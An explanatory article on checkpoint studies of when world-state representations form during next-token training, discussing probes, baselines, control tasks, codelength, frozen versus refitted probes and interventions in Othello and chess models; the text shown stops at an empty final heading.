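# When world-state representations form during training: what checkpoint studies show

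## World states, probes and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a sequence. In ordinary text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from small artificial settings, where a token may be one move in a board game or one symbol from an alphabet of three. The network receives only tokens in training, but some process produced them, such as a game, a robot crossing a grid, or a random system moving between hidden states. The *world state* consists of the facts about that process that are not given directly in the tokens. For example, a transcript of an Othello game lists the squares where the players put their discs, but not the discs' later colours, which may change several times during the game.

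Networks trained only to predict the next token often develop a *world-state representation*, a pattern in their activations (the numbers computed between input and prediction) from which an observer can read the world state. Most research has looked for such patterns in finished networks. In checkpoint studies, researchers save the network many times during training and measure how well the world state can be read from each saved copy. They can then estimate roughly when a representation appears and see what else in the network was changing at the time.

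### Next-token training and the loss

Training starts from random weights. At each position in a sequence, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, averaged over many positions. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of sequences. One such shift is a training step, and a run may last 50,000 steps or 100 million.

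Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT in this way on transcripts of Othello games. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, so sixty squares remain and the vocabulary has sixty tokens. Black has four legal opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, which are equally common in randomly generated games because the board is symmetrical.

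On the first move, a network that spreads its probability evenly over all sixty tokens has a loss of ln 60, about 4.09. One that gives each of the four openings a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. No predictor can average less than that, because nothing before the first move indicates which opening will come. A network that put 0.7 on C5 and 0.1 on each of the others would do better in games that open at C5 and worse in the rest, averaging about 1.82.

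The data, then, set a floor under the loss. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, build on the standard way of splitting the two parts. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities of the next token and $q$ for the network's, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log q(x)\right] \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)} \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

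The first sum is the entropy of the next token. It depends only on the data, so training cannot reduce it. The second is the *excess loss*, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the network's probabilities match the true ones. The overconfident network above has a loss of 1.82, of which 1.39 is entropy and 0.43 is excess.

The lowest possible loss differs from position to position, because some tokens are easier to predict than others. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) write the lowest loss for a whole sequence as a sum over positions, where each term is the entropy of one token given all the earlier ones. For a stationary process, whose statistics do not change over time, these terms never rise as the context grows. Earlier tokens carry evidence about the world state that produced them, and a network that fails to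 extract this evidence has a higher loss than the minimum.

Researchers can compute the loss floor exactly when they have written the random process themselves. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, subtracts the loss of an ideal Bayesian predictor from the network's loss on the same 1,024 held-out sequences. Nobody can do this for natural text from the text alone. Arora and Goyal illustrate the difficulty with Terry Winograd's example of councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader has no doubt who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero, and a model that splits its probability evenly between the two groups has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, all of it excess. However, it takes a human reader to establish that the entropy is zero. For large language models, researchers have only the raw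 loss curve, and an unknown and probably large share of that loss is entropy.

### Layers and the residual stream

Almost all the networks in question are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of $D$ numbers, and then passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, as the equations in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, make plain:

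$$x_t^{l,\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_l^h(x_t^l), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_t^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

Here $t$ is the position in the sequence, $l$ the layer and $h$ the attention head. The running total $x_t$ is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

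Othello-GPT has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, so a researcher can study what the network has computed after the twentieth move by inspecting a vector of 512 numbers at each of several depths. An early layer may not yet encode the position of the discs, and a late layer may no longer encode information that the next prediction doesn't need. A claim that the network represents the board therefore applies to particular layers, and a curve over training tracks only the layers the researcher chose.

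### Reading one square with a linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read one variable from a network's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The usual choice is linear. For a single Othello square it has the form

$$\text{probabilities} = \text{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one layer and position and $W$ is a table of weights with three rows, one for each possible content of the square. Nanda and colleagues label the contents *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Each row of $W$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score for a label measures how far $x$ points that way. Covering the board takes 64 such tables.

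Suppose that Black opens at C5. This encloses the white disc on D5 and turns it black, while the disc on E4 stays white. White is now to move, so the correct label for E4 is *mine*. One move earlier, with Black to play, the same white disc was labelled *yours*. To keep the arithmetic short, let the residual stream have four numbers instead of 512, with $x = (2, -1, 0.5, 1)$, and let the probe for E4 have the weights in this table.

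| Label | Row of $W$ | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | (1, −0.5, 1, 0) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| yours | (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| empty | (−1, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The score for *mine* is 1×2 + (−0.5)×(−1) + 1×0.5 + 0×1 = 3, and the other two scores are calculated the same way. The exponentials of the scores add up to 23.80, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probe correctly classifies E4 as *mine*, with a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If the correct label had been *yours*, the loss would have been 2.17. Training a probe means choosing $W$ to make this loss small over many positions. A program supplies the true labels by playing through the moves. Researchers then report the probe's accuracy on games not used to train it.

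When the variable is a set of quantities, the probe is a linear regression instead of a classifier. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) fit $b \approx Wa + c$, where $a$ is the vector of activations, $b$ a list of probabilities and $c$ a constant, and measure the mean squared error.

Researchers restrict themselves to linear probes because a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a record of the moves alone, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Even a linear probe can work out some features this way. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move sequence, since a filled square never empties, but the colour of its disc in general is not. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because, as *Mechanistic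 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes, a network could encode information in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can detect.

### Four kinds of world state

Four kinds of world state recur in this literature.

- In Othello and chess the world state is the contents of every square, which the moves so far determine exactly, and this is why *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, uses chess to test how well networks track a changing state.
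- In the grid world of Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, it is a robot's position, the direction in which the robot faces and whether an obstacle stands in front of it, after each instruction of a short program.
- For a hidden Markov process, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a visible token at each move, it is the *belief state*: the probabilities that an ideal observer, updating after every token, would give to each hidden state.
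- In ordinary language it is the situation that a text describes, such as who holds an object or whether a container is still full, and *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) looks for it in the vectors at the words that mention each thing.

Board states and belief states are closely related. Shai and colleagues note that in a game with nothing hidden, the position on the board determines the distribution of all future moves, so an ideal observer's belief state amounts to the board. Situations described in text are harder to study because no simulator supplies the true labels, so researchers have to construct them or limit themselves to simple domains.

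### Checkpoints and seeds

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the network's weights at one step of training. Researchers run the same test sequences through every checkpoint and probe the activations each time. Plotting the probe's accuracy or error against the training step gives a *probe curve*. Some studies train a fresh probe at each checkpoint, while others use one frozen probe for all of them, and the two methods measure different things.

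The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can tell when, and how quickly, a representation formed. Jin and Rinard record the network's activations every 4,000 steps, or roughly every 5% of training. A representation that took 1% of training to form would look like a jump between two neighbouring points, and one that formed in the first few thousand steps would already be there at the first measurement. Other studies space their measurements logarithmically, so more of them come early, when the loss usually falls fastest. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) takes about 78 checkpoints in a run of 50,000 steps. Farrugia-Roberts measures at every step for the first thousand and then about a hundred times for each tenfold increase in the step count. This is much finer than in most studies, and is practical because the networks have only about 142,000 parameters.

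A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, which are its starting weights and, usually, the order of its training data. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses eight seeds that differ only in those two respects. When an artificial process generates the data, a study can also use separate seeds for the process and the weights, as *Beliefs in feedback* does. Showing that a feature forms at a certain step, or before another feature, requires several seeds, because a single run cannot show whether the timing is typical of training or due to that run's random choices.

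### From whether to when

The Othello work of 2022 asked whether a network trained only on moves would represent the board internally. Li and colleagues concluded that theirs did, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that a linear probe could read the board. Both groups probed finished networks. Starting in 2023, Jin and Rinard tracked their probe results through training, and Shai and colleagues examined several stages of training to check that the structure they saw was learned. In June 2026, Farrugia-Roberts made the course of training the subject of study. When and how world models emerge remains an open question. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), which applies the Othello methods to Sudoku, lists it among the things that people who want inspectable AI systems need to understand.

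Later work has focused on three questions, one of which is which features a network learns first. The parts of a world state may form at different times. For example, a network may represent occupancy before colour, or a robot's heading before its position. A network can also reduce its loss a lot by learning only *low-order token statistics*, meaning how often single tokens, pairs and other short runs occur. If it learns these first, a falling loss early in training does not show that any world state has formed.

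Another question is whether a representation forms abruptly or gradually. The word "emergent", which appears in the titles of several of these papers, does not settle this. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use it for a world model that is not already contained in the output the network must produce, and they distinguish this from the sense in which a property appears suddenly during training. Testing for suddenness requires choosing an *onset step*, the step at which the probe curve first clears a stated threshold above its level in the untrained network, and then measuring how long the rest of the rise takes.

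The last question is how the formation of a representation relates to the loss. Loss curves often have plateaus, where the loss barely changes, followed by a fast drop. A representation might form during the plateau and make the drop possible, form along with the drop, or keep sharpening long after the loss has levelled off. We can't tell from timing alone which change caused the other. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so a network could learn a feature that matters for only a few of them and barely change the loss.

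## What a fresh probe at each checkpoint can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher trains a new probe at every checkpoint of a network, and probe accuracy climbs from 70% to 95% over the first tenth of training. These results show only that the variable is *decodable*, meaning that someone with the activations and the right labels could predict it. They don't establish the stronger claim that training has organised the activations into a simple structure that sorts cases by the variable's value. Nor do they establish the strongest claim, that the network uses the variable, so that its predictions would change if that structure changed. The researcher supplies the labels and fits the probe, and the network may not use the information the probe finds.

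Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a clear gap between how well probes decoded a feature and how much accuracy depended on the probe's directions. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the next closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. The depth at each position is the number of brackets open there. Probes decoded depth well by step 5,000 of a 500,000-step run. When the researchers deleted the depth probe's directions from the residual stream of networks trained on harder versions of the task, accuracy on widely separated bracket pairs did not fall. When they instead blocked the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener, accuracy fell by 0.967, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014. The networks may still use depth,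 since further tests inside the attention mechanism suggested that depth helps to compute which positions they attend to.

Probes can also succeed where the network's own answers are wrong. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a fresh linear probe picked out the correct answer on all eight tasks at checkpoints where the network could not yet produce it. Even in such cases, information about the correct answer may have reached the output scores, as an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows. Suppose the correct answer is A or B with equal odds. The network always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. It always chooses A, so it is wrong half the time. A probe on the network's activations gets all those cases right, but so would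 a decoder that saw only the output scores. A fair test therefore compares a probe on the activations with a probe on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on trials that a late checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, a public language model, got wrong, and detected no advantage for the activations.

### What an untrained network passes on

Decodability itself means little without a baseline. Occupancy in Othello, which is a linear function of the moves, is the simplest case. Let $m_{i,s}$ be 1 if move $i$ was on square $s$ and 0 otherwise. For any square outside the centre,

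$$\text{occupied}_s(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} m_{i,s}.$$

An untrained transformer gives each of the sixty moves a random vector, and its attention heads add up the vectors of earlier moves in arbitrary proportions. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe can often recover which ones were added. This is why probes on an untrained Othello-GPT are more accurate than always guessing "empty". Li and colleagues (2022) attributed the result to a random network preserving some information about the moves.

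A trained network also needs only one round of copying, by the first layer's attention heads, to represent which squares are filled. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe separated empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy just before those heads and 98.9% just after them.

If a probe scores above chance on the untrained network, a study that measures onset from chance would date the supposed representation to before training began. Running the same probe at step 0 and measuring from that score avoids this error. The score could still rise during early training even if the network computes nothing about the board beyond which squares are filled, because training may make the record of past moves easier to read.

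### How much of the work the probe does

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose the *control task* to gauge how much of a powerful probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. They call accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

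| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem, but dropout, the usual way to limit a probe, did not reliably do so.

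Selectivity can rank two sets of activations differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can read the identity of the word more easily from the first layer. Similarly, if a network gradually discarded the exact identity of its input tokens during training, selectivity would rise between checkpoints even though the real variable had become no easier to read. A checkpoint study should therefore plot the real and control accuracy curves separately.

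Controls that give each word a random label also don't catch probes that rely on position. In Othello, for example, a probe can largely infer how full the board is from the move number alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem by shuffling the real labels among cases at the same position, so a probe can beat the control only by using information other than position. On average, the real probes' AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.284 higher than the controls' for one language model and 0.263 higher for another.

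There are good objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model of a control task only memorises labels, so the task is a poor imitation of language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in a control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests showed the opposite. I would treat low selectivity as a reason to distrust a probe, but I wouldn't conclude much from small differences.

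### How much data the probe gets

A probe that has too few training examples can miss a faint representation and find it only later, when it has grown stronger. The onset step then depends on the researcher's data budget. A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let the activations for "mine" and "yours" form two round clouds in $D = 512$ dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, whose centres lie a distance $d$ on either side of the origin. The probe estimates the direction between them by averaging $n$ labelled examples. Its estimate contains random error of squared length about $D/n$, and its accuracy on new cases is roughly

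$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{d^2 + D/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that $d$ doubles from one checkpoint to the next.

| Checkpoint | $d$ | Accuracy with 50 examples | Accuracy with 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 53% | 66% |
| Middle | 1 | 62% | 83% |
| Late | 2 | 86% | 98% |

With an onset threshold of 80%, the onset falls at the middle checkpoint when the probe has the larger training budget and at the late checkpoint when it has the smaller one, although the network is the same. Nanda and colleagues had ample data for their Othello probes, with 3.5 million games available and no improvement after about 100,000 samples. When data are scarcer, a study can report results at several budgets. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports four, from 25 to 500 examples per class.

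Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn the budget into part of the measurement. They ask how many bits it would take to send all the labels to somebody who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next one. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the *codelength* is

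$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Take 1,000 labels with two possible values, split into a block of 100 and a block of 900. The first block costs 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 examples gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, the rest cost 0.152 bits each and the total is 237 bits. If it manages only 0.6, the total is 763 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 examples, so accuracy would hide the difference. A second version of the method charges directly for describing the probe's weights, and Voita and Titov found that the two versions agree.

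On ELMo's bottom layer, accuracy was higher for the control task than for the real one (96.3% against 93.7%), but the codelength was 267 kilobits for the control task and 163 for the real one. Across ten probe designs on that layer, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by codelength gave the right order in all ten. Codelength also separates trained from untrained networks, but less sharply. In one comparison, training raised accuracy from 95.7% to 97.8% and shortened the code from 273 to 209 kilobits.

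Codelength suits checkpoint studies because probe accuracy often levels off too early, while codelength can keep falling. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018) found that probe scores stayed almost flat while the representations were changing in ways that affected the model's predictions, and concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports a similar problem with pretraining checkpoints. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) measured codelength on 290 checkpoints of the language model BERT, covering five seeds, and expressed each result as a share of the codelength at step 0.

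### Black and white, mine and yours

A linear probe trained on the wrong labels fails even if it is well controlled and has unlimited data. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each Othello square as black, white or empty. On a network trained on random games, the probes' error rate was between 20.4% and 23.1% at every layer, only a few percentage points lower than on an untrained network. The error rate of a probe with one hidden layer was as low as 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

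In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda examined the same trained network and noticed a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same pair with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. He trained one linear probe on odd moves, when Black is to play, and another on even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and the direction separating black from white in one was almost exactly the negative of that in the other, so the network was encoding whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

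Algebra shows why a single linear black/white probe cannot work on both players' turns. Let $r$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when $r$ and $p$ have the same sign. Given these two features, a linear probe computes $ar + bp + c$ and answers "black" if the result is positive. Its scores for the two kinds of black disc are $a+b+c$ and $-a-b+c$, and its scores for the two kinds of white disc are $a-b+c$ and $-a+b+c$. Each pair adds up to $2c$, but to classify every disc correctly, the first sum would have to be positive and the second would not. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $r$ and $p$ nonlinearly, and Nanda suspects that the successful nonlinear probe did this.

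In Li and colleagues' data, the linear black/white probes scored between roughly 75% and 80% beyond the first layer or so, which suggests that they detected occupancy and little else. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76%. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, linear accuracy reached 99.6%.

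If researchers had run the black/white probe at every checkpoint, they would probably have seen a low, nearly flat curve and wrongly concluded that no linear board representation ever formed. An untrained baseline, a control task and more data would not have corrected this mistake. The warning sign was the large gap between linear and nonlinear probes, and splitting the data by whose turn it was revealed the explanation. A checkpoint study can compare linear and nonlinear probes and split the data by turn.

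### When the direction rotates

A fresh probe can also hide a change in where the network encodes a variable, because the researcher refits the probe at each checkpoint.

Suppose a network's activations consist of two numbers, and let $s$ be +1 for *mine* and −1 for *yours*. At checkpoint A, the first number is $s$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.61, and the second is only noise. A probe that reads the sign of the first number is right about 95% of the time. By checkpoint B, the two numbers have swapped roles, so a fresh probe reads the second number and again scores about 95%. The frozen probe from A still reads the first number and scores 50%, which is chance. A plot of fresh-probe accuracy would show no change between A and B, even though the direction encoding $s$ had turned by 90 degrees.

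For smaller or larger turns, the frozen probe's accuracy in this example is $\Phi(\cos\theta/0.61)$, where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation.

| Rotation between checkpoints | Fresh probe at B | Frozen probe from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95% | 95% |
| 30° | 95% | 92% |
| 60° | 95% | 79% |
| 90° | 95% | 50% |
| 180° | 95% | 5% |

A frozen probe that scores 5% still carries all the information, but with the sign reversed, much like Nanda's odd-move probe applied to even moves.

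If the frozen and fresh probes both score well, the network still encodes the variable in about the same way. If only the fresh probe does, the variable is still decodable but the frozen probe no longer fits. This could happen because the representation rotated or because all the activations shifted to one side of the frozen probe's decision boundary. If both score badly, no linear probe trained on those labels decodes the variable well at that layer, although another layer may encode it. If the frozen probe beats the fresh one, that points to a fault in the measurement, since training the fresh probe could have produced the same weights. The fresh probe probably had too little data.

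Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a probe frozen at the start with one refitted at each checkpoint, using public checkpoints of a language model during reinforcement learning on code. The task was to recall which word a prompt had paired with which item. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for the refitted one, so the frozen probe had gone out of date. However, they note that these results do not show how much of the change was rotation and how much was lost information.

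How quickly a probe goes out of date seems to depend on the variable and the stage of training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces their probes picked out, where 0° means identical and 90° means unrelated. The angles were around 60° within a single BERT training run and above 80° between runs with different seeds, so a probe frozen in one run is unlikely to work in another. By contrast, a probe in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), trained at step 200,000 to predict a model's benchmark performance, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for the authorship of a text transferred with little loss between base models and their post-trained versions, at least at the positions of the text itself. Neither benchmark performance nor authorship is a world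 state, so these results show only that a frozen probe can keep working through a lot of training.

### Intervening on the activations

To show that a network uses a variable, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe direction to the residual stream at each layer to turn a *yours* disc into a *mine* disc, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The 2022 study's more elaborate method, which adjusts the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe decodes the new board, left 0.12.

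Repeating such a test at each checkpoint would give a curve to use alongside the decodability curve. But the timing of the new curve is hard to interpret, because the intervention is derived from the probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha took trials that Pythia-1.4B got wrong and pushed the activations towards either the correct answer or the answer their probe had read out.

| Training step | Errors repaired, pushing towards the correct answer | Errors repaired, pushing towards the probe's answer |
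|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 of 324 | 3 of 324 |
| 8,000 | 239 of 298 | 56 of 298 |
| 143,000 | 241 of 271 | 174 of 271 |

The network responded strongly to the correct push by step 8,000, while the probe-guided push became effective much later. Much of the later growth may therefore come from a better probe rather than a change in how the network uses its activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha leave the question open, partly because the layer they pushed on also differed between checkpoints.

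A failed intervention is also ambiguous. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and Nanda found hints that this led the network to store features redundantly. If so, deleting one copy of a feature may change little even though the network relies on that feature.

### Conditions against trivial world models

In their 2025 paper on what the term "world model" should mean, Li and colleagues put several of these tests into one definition. Let $\alpha$ be the process that turns the world into the network's input, and let $f_1$ be the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a function $g$ of the activations and a function $\varphi$ of the world such that

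$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In Othello, $\varphi$ maps the state of the game to the contents of the squares, and $g$ is the probe. Both must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones for $g$, because otherwise any network would qualify.

They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Whether a square is occupied fails this test for linear probes, because it is a sum over moves. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A probe for legal moves would fail this test, because Othello-GPT's training requires it to put that information in its predictions. A world model is *causal* if the output, or some simplified aspect of it, depends on the world model in a predictable way. They call it causally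 complete if it determines the whole output, and they doubt that anyone will find such a model in a system like ChatGPT.

The definition is for a single network, but it extends easily to checkpoints. The input doesn't change during training, so a linear probe on the raw moves gives the same baseline for every checkpoint. The network's output does change, so researchers have to probe the output scores again at each checkpoint to test for emergence.

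A probe on the input is hard to compare with a probe on the activations because the two differ in size. A full record of 59 moves, with 60 possible values each, takes 3,540 numbers, while the residual stream has 512, so a linear probe on the moves has many more weights to fit. Li and colleagues suggest comparing against a random function that maps the input to a space the same size as the activations. An untrained network is one such function, so the score at step 0 is a rough test of whether the world model is learned. The definition also leaves open how accurate a probe must be, because real networks satisfy these equations only approximately.

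### What a checkpoint study should report

Papers can easily omit some of the choices that most affect a probe curve. A study that estimates when a representation forms should state at least the following.

- The labels, at least one alternative set of labels, and the score of a small nonlinear probe alongside the linear one.
- The strictest sensible baseline. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes chose among 25 possible answers, only six of which appeared in the prompt. On Pythia-1.4B's final layer, their probe scored 9.6 times the chance level for 25 answers but only 2.3 times the chance level for six.
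- How the researchers chose the layer. Picking the best layer by its test score inflates the result, and Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their own earlier plots for this reason. Near the baseline, it could make a representation seem to appear too early.
- The probe's design, the number of training examples, the effect of changing that number, and a measure such as codelength that does not stop at 100%.
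- Fresh and frozen probe curves on the same plot, with the step at which the researchers froze the probe.
- The first checkpoint. If the score already clears the threshold there, the onset is "at or before" that step. The earliest official checkpoint of the BERT models that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied was step 20,000, by which time many scores were close to final, so they trained the models again and saved 29 earlier checkpoints.
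- Interventions at several checkpoints, with random directions of the same size for comparison, and their effect on all test cases. At step 8,000, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe-guided push repaired some of Pythia-1.4B's errors but damaged enough correct answers to lower its overall accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238.
- Whether the score counts individual squares or only whole boards, because an all-or-nothing score can make gradual learning look sudden.

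## Board states in Othello and chess models during training

Much of the early evidence that next-token training produces world-state representations comes from models trained on Othello and chess. Researchers have measured how well probes decode the board state before and after training, but have published much less about the steps in between.

### Before and after training

Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT before training, when its weights were random, and again after training on 20 million randomly generated games. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on the same kind of games and probed it with the labels *mine*, *yours* and *empty*. The last row of the table comes from Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, and the other rows come from Li and colleagues. Each figure is the percentage of squares that a probe classified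 correctly from the residual stream after that layer.

| Network and probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, linear, black/white | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Untrained, nonlinear, black/white | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Trained, nonlinear, black/white | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
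| Trained, linear, mine/yours | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

In the untrained network, the linear score falls slightly with depth, probably because each random layer scrambles the record of past moves a little more. In the trained network, the scores rise through most of the layers.

The table has no untrained baseline for the mine/yours labels. Nanda and colleagues report a linear baseline, but their probes scored only 34% to 37% on an untrained network, while a probe that always answers "empty" would score about 53%. A properly fitted probe should do at least that well, so the low figures may come from a problem in fitting or scoring the probes. The 71% to 75% that Li and colleagues found is a safer baseline for measuring onset. For trained networks, the scores that Nanda and colleagues report with mine/yours labels match those of Hazineh and colleagues to within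 0.1 points at every layer.

The final probe accuracy also depends on the training data. When Li and colleagues trained on roughly 112,000 games by human players instead of 20 million random ones, the best nonlinear probe reached 90.6% accuracy, and the network's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the small dataset caused the weaker results. He trained two chess networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each token was one character of a game's written record, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

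His linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, for 13 options in all. He fitted separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves, which avoids the problem that made the black/white probes fail in Othello.

| Chess network | Squares, untrained (%) | Squares, trained (%) | Player strength, untrained (%) | Player strength, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
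| 8 layers | 75.0 | 99.1 | 70.2 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers | 74.7 | 99.6 | 69.3 | 90.5 |

The scores come from the best layer of each network. The player-strength probes classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The 75% accuracy on squares in the untrained networks is less impressive than it looks, because a chessboard never has more than 32 pieces on its 64 squares, so guessing "empty" is right at least half the time. Board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer network, while the 16-layer network reached similar accuracy only at layer 12. A checkpoint study that tracked only layer 6 of both networks would probably understate how much of the board the deeper one had learned.

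Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained 8-layer networks on Othello and on variants with altered rules, and found that probes were less accurate at early layers than at later ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, analyzed the standard Othello-GPT after layer 5 because the board was highly decodable there. They also found that even the fully trained network gives some probability to illegal moves, rising to 7.1% by the 58th move. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the network's top choice.

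### What the two ends leave open

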